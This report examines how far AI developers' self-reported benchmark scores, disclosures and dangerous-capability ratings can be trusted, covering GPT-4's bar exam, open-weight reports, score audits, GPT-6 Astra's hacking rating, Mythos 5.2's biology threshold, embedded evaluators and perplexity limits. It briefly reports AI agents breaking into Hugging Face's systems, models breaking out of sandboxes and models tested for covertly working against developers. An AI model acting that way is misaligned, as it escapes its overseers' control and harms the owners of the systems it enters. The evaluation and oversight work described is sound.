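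The two percentiles compare GPT-4 with different groups of people. OpenAI gave no source for its figure, and the organisers of the Uniform Bar Exam don't publish percentiles. Martínez found that a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July one.

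| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's figure (probably February takers) | About 90th | – |
| July takers | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam but questioned how the researchers who ran the simulation had graded the essays. Those researchers rejected the conclusion that GPT-4's reported percentile was too high, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

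OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213 on the same exam, so GPT-4 gained 85 points whichever comparison group is used. A competitor would have learned more from the two scores than from the percentile, which made GPT-4 look better than most practising lawyers when it was probably about average among people who had passed.

### What 40 reports on open-weight models contain

Reports on open-weight models also have large gaps, even though their developers have less to hide because anyone can download the model. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 reports from 2020 to 2026, chosen at random from 64 linked in the documentation of transformers, a widely used code library that the company Hugging Face maintains for running open models.

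| What the developers did | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---:|
| Reran the models they compared against under one setup | 8 |
| Copied some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
| Included any third-party evaluation | 8 |
| Described the mixture of training data fully enough to rebuild it | 2 |
| Gave the number of training tokens | 29 |
| Gave the training compute | 12 |
| Gave the data mixture, token count and compute together | 1 |

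A score copied from another developer's report can mislead even if both developers measured correctly. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report that the difference came from the software that ran the test. A developer that tested its own model with the higher-scoring program and copied a rival's score from the lower-scoring one could report a 15-point lead over an identical model.

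The count of eight reports that reran their rivals' models excludes another 20 that Türkoğlu's table marks as "mixed", which seems to mean that the developers reran some models and copied the scores of others. Rerunning a rival's model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a developer knows its own model better and has little reason to find the best settings for someone else's.

Third parties may have evaluated a model even if its technical report includes no outside evaluation. DeepSeek V4's report has none, for instance, but CAISI tested the model. Outsiders often can't start testing until the weights are public, and by then the developer has usually written its report.

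Competitors also read these reports to find out which ideas made a model better. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims that some part of a model's design or training was new. Developers had compared models with and without the new part, while keeping the size, data and number of training tokens the same, for only 19 of these claims. There was no comparison at all for 34. A company that copies one of the untested ideas may be copying something that made no difference.

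Training compute figures help governments judge how much a model depended on scarce chips. Türkoğlu's table shows that DeepSeek disclosed the training compute for its V3 model but not for V4. This makes it harder for the US to judge how much its chip export controls are limiting the company.

Language models produced all these counts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that the passages the models quoted were in the reports, but no person has checked whether the models interpreted them correctly.

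The two readers agreed least about the data mixture. Türkoğlu measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often the readers agreed, $P_o$, with how often they would have agreed by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two models agreed on the data mixture in 75 percent of cases, but chance would have produced about 64 percent, so kappa was only 0.30. Kappa was 0.67 for how well developers had tested the ideas they claimed were new, and at least 0.73 for the other six items that Türkoğlu measured. The finding that only one report disclosed the data mixture, token count and compute together is therefore uncertain. The true number can't be much above 12, though, because only 12 reports disclosed the compute.

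The sample probably makes open-weight developers' disclosure look better than it is. Türkoğlu could not include the models with the least documentation, because 80 of the 171 model architectures in the library had no linked paper. Of the 40 reports, 14 date from 2023 or earlier and some describe academic experiments more than product launches. None covers a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

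### What the largest audit of scores can show

Reuel and colleagues' audit of published scores also covers closed models. As of June 2026, organisations' scores differed by more than 5 percent in 51.9 percent of the 181 metric groups that the researchers could compare.

A metric group consists of every score that organisations have reported for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues flag the group if

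$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{top of the scale} - \text{bottom of the scale}} > 0.05$$

On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 percent, this means a gap of more than five points. Chance is more likely to produce such a gap when more organisations report a score. Suppose five organisations each test the same model on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and its true score is about 90 percent. Through luck alone, their highest and lowest scores could differ by as much as five points on average.

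Some of the gaps are much too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems, range from 84.7 percent on the website LLM Stats to 98.9 percent from Artificial Analysis. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 percent according to Hugging Face and 61.8 percent according to Arcadia Impact, which also tests models. Neither organisation made Llama, so exaggeration by Meta can't explain the gap. They may well have tested different models, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes.

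The database may also have mixed up some benchmarks. Organisations write the same name in different ways, so the researchers built a program to match them. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of scoring rules and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. Treating two benchmarks as one can create a false disagreement, while splitting one benchmark into two can hide a real disagreement because each organisation's result then looks like the only one reported. The program probably does better on the well-known benchmarks that several organisations report.

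The audit gives a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2 percent, across all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, or about 65 of about 900 pairs. But several organisations had used the same scoring rule in only 181 groups, so most of the 900 pairs seem to count as agreeing only because nobody could compare their scores. Among comparable pairs, at least 36 percent (65 of 181) would have diverged. The true rate is probably closer to 51.9 percent than to 7.2 percent.

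The database shows scores from only one party for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, partly because some entries are missing. For example, it lists only OpenAI's score for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, although Epoch AI had published its own by October 2025. Independent checks are still rare, but the figure slightly overstates how rare.

Missing entries may also help explain why developers had filled in 0.0 percent of the basic settings fields and outside testers 16.6 percent. For agentic benchmarks, the researchers also looked for the test plan and its limits, such as a token budget, and found neither in any result. But testers sometimes publish their limits, as CAISI did, so an empty field may mean only that nobody copied the information into the database. Developers probably disclose fewer settings than outside testers, but more than the 0.0 percent recorded.

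The benchmarks' own documentation scores even lower, with a median of 10.7 percent of 28 fields filled in, mostly because the database has no matching information card for 424 of the 635 benchmarks. Benchmarks without a card necessarily have most fields empty. For GPT-5, benchmarks with cards were 93 percent complete and the rest 11 percent.

### Careful reruns also disagree

Batzner and colleagues, who built the collection of results behind this audit, also tested how well honest testers can reproduce each other's work. They used Stanford University's HELM benchmarks, whose operators publish each model's answer to every question. They reran 14 of them on three small open models, Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon, and compared the results with HELM's records question by question.

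On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, none of the answers from the two tests could be compared. Both tests had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, chosen by the same instructions. But an update to a common data-processing program had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the instructions selected 1,000 different questions. Anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

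HELM gave Pythia zero on a reasoning benchmark because the model's answers appeared to be empty. Pythia had begun each answer with a line break, which the test software treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, the answers were no longer empty and some earned points.

The third cause was randomness. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of results agreed on about 92 percent of individual scores for all three models. HELM's settings let a model choose its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it has a probability *p* of getting a question right, two runs give the same result with probability

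$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a model attempts the same question twice independently, the chance that both answers are right or both are wrong is 92 percent for a question it gets right 4 percent of the time, but only 50 percent for one it gets right half the time. Disagreements between runs largely cancel out over a long test, so the model's total score may barely change.

Batzner and colleagues couldn't fully explain some smaller differences, mostly in Pythia's answers. They suspect these came from details of how the model ran, such as how precisely the computer stored its numbers. Testers rarely record these details. For example, 98 percent of the database's results don't include which online service, if any, ran the model.

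These were old, small models answering single questions, and the testers had the weights, the software and the published settings. Outsiders who test a new closed model on a coding benchmark usually know less about the developer's setup, and much more can go wrong. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. But accidents should lower a developer's scores about as often as they raise them. If outsiders got lower scores than the developer across many benchmarks, it would be likelier that the developer had set up its own model better or published its best runs than that the gaps were accidental.

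### What closed developers disclose, and why they keep secrets

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies, including some that keep their models' weights private, on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the previous year, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI found that neither shared any information about its training data.

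Companies may not have become as secretive as the fall in the average score suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.

The index is also weak evidence of whether a company's benchmark scores are reliable. It covers subjects such as environmental impact, so a company can gain points for disclosures that have nothing to do with capability. Newer models have since replaced those it scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that for seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, the researchers worked from reports the companies had submitted themselves.

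Developers have good reason to keep a model's architecture and training method secret from competitors, because the rivals that most want to know how far to trust a score are also the most likely to copy the model. To prevent misuse, developers also have good reason to withhold anything that would help someone build a dangerous model, including some details of the dangerous-capability tests they describe in system cards.

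Neither reason justifies leaving out the ordinary test settings. Knowing the temperature, the token budget or the number of attempts at a mathematics problem would let a competitor repeat the test but would give it very little advantage. Developers have other reasons to omit these settings, since collecting them takes work and a developer whose high score depended on an unusual setup might not want readers to know.

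In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI suggested, as a compromise, sharing further technical details with selected outsiders who could advise it on what to publish. That doesn't help a foreign government unless it trusts the outsiders. Türkoğlu's proposal is less demanding: developers who can't disclose a fact should at least state that they are withholding it. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it listed what it had left out about GPT-4. If a report doesn't mention the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether the developer withheld it, forgot it or assumed that everyone would expect a single attempt.

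## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2: developers' ratings of dangerous capabilities

Developers usually want their models to score as high as possible, except on the dangerous-capability tests in a system card. A high score there for hacking or for helping to make biological weapons can lead to restrictions and lost sales, so readers have to consider whether the company has understated the danger. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking, and a British government test has since supported that rating. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological weapons, a judgment that is much harder for outsiders to check.

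### What a high danger rating costs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are rules that the companies wrote for themselves. Both set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

Safeguards can drive customers away. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which is mainly for organisations it has vetted. Fable's filters block most biology research. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking the first version of Fable to help rewrite a genomics program in another programming language. The filter immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to an older model.

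Governments can do developers much more harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could no longer legally offer either model to anyone who wasn't a US citizen, including some of its own employees. It had no way to check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew both models. The government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiations.

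Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that someone had reported to the government. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay by an anonymous biologist, argues that Anthropic partly brought the order on itself. Amodei had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. The essay doesn't show that these remarks caused the order, but another company could easily have concluded that saying less was safer.

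Alarming claims can also help a company, because a model that would be dangerous in a hacker's hands sounds very capable, and the publicity may attract investors. In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill is also part of the product, since companies pay to find flaws in their own software. At launch, Anthropic advertised that Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

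Companies probably have a stronger incentive to understate biological danger than hacking ability, because it would be much harder to advertise that a model can replace a weapons scientist. They can also leave out a test, as Z.ai did when it reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2. If companies ever agreed to limit how capable their models could be, they would have another reason to report low scores.

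### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking

A model reaches the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

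OpenAI sold the model despite the rating, but with stronger safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company has less reason to avoid a "Critical" rating if it can release the model within a month of first saying the rating was possible.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives outside evidence on the first route to the threshold. Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14 and 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Astra was clearly a large improvement, but these results don't show that it could exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened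 systems.

### The British test

UK AISI's test is more relevant to the second route. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike UK AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weakness. The testers told the models only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

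| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gave the fastest run's time in its headline, but the typical run took three times as long.

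Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes is $p^{12}$, which falls to 5 percent when

$$p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate below about 78 percent on Zero Energy. But repeating the test on that network gives little evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

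AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concluded that the two models could, without human help, break into a more secure network than the one AISI had used in April. That fits OpenAI's rating, but the test had limits. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network had automatic protection software but no security team to respond to an attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

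The most serious problem was a setup error that gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. The models therefore skipped much of the work of breaking in from outside. This weakens the case under OpenAI's own definition, which requires a complete attack.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network also differed from a real company's in that it was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.

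Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access or human help, and UK AISI thinks that better software around them or a larger budget could improve their results, so it treats the result as the minimum the models can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

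Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The released model may perform differently, but a large difference is unlikely because the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the cyberattack test every time.

OpenAI's rating looks about right, though there is some doubt about whether either model has shown that it can complete an attack from the outside. The rating was also useful to governments because it came almost three months before UK AISI published its results. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. In this case, the developer's own assessment would have informed a government better than the independent testers' forecast.

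### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities.

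Anthropic has for some time had limited confidence that its models fall short of CB-2. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2, which is even more capable, was still below it.

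An important part of the evidence was an exercise in which experts used the model for up to 16 hours on difficult research problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

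Fifteen eight-hour working days are 120 hours, so the model made the experts about 7.5 times as fast. This figure is rough because it relies on the graders' estimate of how long the work would take without the model. A comparison with similar, unaided teams would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic relies more on the quality of the work to argue that the model is below CB-2. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and cited studies that were only loosely relevant. A weapons programme that relied on it instead of an expert might well waste months on ideas that would never work.

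However, the test setup may have lowered these scores. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, and Anthropic said the model did not necessarily cause them. A determined group could fix such problems or build its own tools.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have put the model above it. The time saved rose by almost 80 percent from one model to the next, and without a stated limit, readers can't tell how much further it could rise before Anthropic would change the rating.

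Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened. Each model so far has improved a little on the last, but someone may eventually find a way around the weaknesses they share. If the model's main weakness is poor judgement, for example, a user who finds a way to filter out its bad ideas could suddenly achieve much more with it. The model would still get a low score in an exercise run before that discovery.

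This criticism seems fair. The exercise measures what particular experts could do with the model in 16 hours, soon after Anthropic built it, but attackers could spend months learning to use it. Anthropic could partly address this by repeating the exercise with people who had used the model for several months, and by announcing in advance what result would trigger CB-2.

### Who could check the biology judgement

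A customer can't check the rating by asking Fable questions about biology, because Anthropic uses a different model, Opus 5, to answer any that Fable's filter blocks. Researchers can apply for access to Mythos, but Anthropic alone decides who gets it.

UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. This is good evidence that Anthropic allowed outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that any of them repeated the biology exercise.

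The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is better placed to judge biological risk. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. But the risk report came out before Mythos 5.2, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

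### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to a model's risks, because some is commercially sensitive and some would help attackers. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

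In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary considerably between evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
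| SecureBio, for Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm information from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

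OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, and to delay publication, but it can't ask Apollo Research for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

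These rights help a reader more than a promise of independence would. If an evaluator must disclose that it has removed evidence, the reader at least knows to give the conclusion less weight. A delay can still make the finding much less useful. Companies now release models every few weeks, so a report published two months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

Critics say the OpenAI agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo's six staff have four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an initial pilot of only six weeks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. Von Arx objected that evaluators could not read the company's internal chat and could speak freely only with pre-approved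 employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no established standards and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

More fundamentally, the four assessments are limited as evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, because they mainly concern how the models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect misbehaviour. None is designed to check the Critical rating. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

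Both companies also choose their evaluators. A rival government may reasonably trust METR's competence and still worry about what METR was allowed to examine. Outsiders can more easily assess UK AISI's published test because UK AISI describes the task, the number of attempts and the faults in the setup.

### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

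SB 53's ban has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception would probably protect Anthropic's CB-2 judgement even if it proved wrong, because the company has disclosed evidence for and against it. The state would have a stronger case against a company that had hidden a high test result. The ban doesn't cover benchmark scores unrelated to catastrophic risk.

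The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models by the time they put it on the European market. Under the EU's AI Act, which is binding, the European Commission can demand information and fine a company that supplies incorrect or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026.

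New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to those in California's law, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

No regulator seems to have fined a developer for a misleading danger rating. But California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attorney general's quoted accusations concern OpenAI's control of its models and its safety culture, so the case may not settle how courts would treat a developer that understated a model's capabilities.

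Even the largest of these fixed fines is small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The European fine could be much larger, and a proven lie would also damage a company's reputation with customers and governments. These laws probably discourage outright falsehoods more than they discourage choosing an easy test or interpreting an uncertain result favourably.

### Models that only the developer has used

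Companies usually publish danger ratings when they release a model, although they can use it internally before then. On 7 August, OpenAI gave the public almost four weeks' notice that Astra might be Critical, but outsiders still couldn't test it without special access. No general rule requires companies to give the public that much notice.

Internal use matters because AI models now help build their successors. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for the risk from such acceleration. Mowshowitz accepted the company's judgement on biology but rejected this one.

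Regulators receive some information about internal models. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting its computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Foreign governments generally can't read these reports.

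System cards can also change after release. The log in the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI (2026) added results from updated behaviour tests on 22 September and an appendix about its personal agents a week later. An analyst who cites a rating should therefore keep a dated copy of the card.

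## Perplexity: a proposed limit that rests on self-reported figures

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities, defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Only the developer and anyone it gives access to can measure an unreleased model's perplexity, so each party to an agreement would have to trust its competitors' figures or find a way to check them. Anthropic replied in December with its own figures and argued that perplexity would make a poor limit.

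### What OpenAI proposed

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models. His example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

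Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability, since people could lose control of even a well-behaved system if they couldn't understand it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each one. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but wanted developers to use it alongside other tests.

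The proposal has few of the terms an agreement would need. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted. He also didn't say who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone. The later post left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

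### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next, $t_i$, the probability $p(t_i)$ in view of the text before it, its perplexity is

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i)\right)$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

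OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Perplexities are hard to compare between companies because each company has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 and its tokens average four bytes (about four English letters), while another has a perplexity of 11.3 and its tokens average five bytes. On 20 bytes of text, the first model makes five predictions that cost 3 bits each, or 15 bits in total. The second makes four predictions that cost 3.5 bits each, or 14 bits. The second model predicts the text better even though its perplexity is higher. Dividing by the length of the tokens corrects for this:

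$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\log_2 PPL}{\text{average bytes per token}}$$

The first model scores 0.75 bits per byte and the second 0.70.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and GPT-4o about 0.904. If the new tokens were just 5 percent longer, a model only as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96, so the nearly equal scores would understate GPT-4o's improvement.

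Bits per byte fixes only the tokeniser problem. For their scores to be comparable, two companies also have to test their models on the same text, and the choice of text can favour one of them. A model trained on a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code well, regardless of its other abilities.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft published

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in return. The losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to a detailed Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

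Anthropic's numbers may be in different units from OpenAI's. Compared directly, they would make Claude 1 look far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released more than three years later. At four bytes per token, Astra's 0.761 converts to about 0.27 bits per byte, which is within Anthropic's range. The conversion still wouldn't show which company is ahead, because developers test on different text, as Pachocki acknowledges.

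The figures are more useful for following one company over time. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. By September the company had a model that predicted text better than Fable 5.2, which was still its best public model in early December. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, with a log-perplexity of 0.732 on OpenAI's own test. An analyst who estimates the capability lag from public models alone will underestimate how far ahead these companies are internally.

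Microsoft produced the only figure from another company that readers can compare directly with OpenAI's. Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text. It got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the company's access to the text a special case. The result also didn't replicate any of OpenAI's scores, because Microsoft was measuring its own model.

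### What pretraining loss misses

Kaplan's strongest evidence is that some models with nearly the same loss differ greatly in ability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems or behaving well. This can make the model much more capable, but the published loss doesn't change, because it describes the model before that stage.

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

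| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already listed this weakness in his essay and proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Kaplan's figures show how much those measurements would have to cover.

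The index scores are self-reported too. Anthropic ran its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra may not be real. The much larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to attribute to settings, and outsiders can test released models.

US laws already have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that were the most capable available. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that rules based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective if companies found other ways to improve their models. Kaplan considers loss a better guide to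 ability than computing power, because better methods now let companies do more with the same number of operations.

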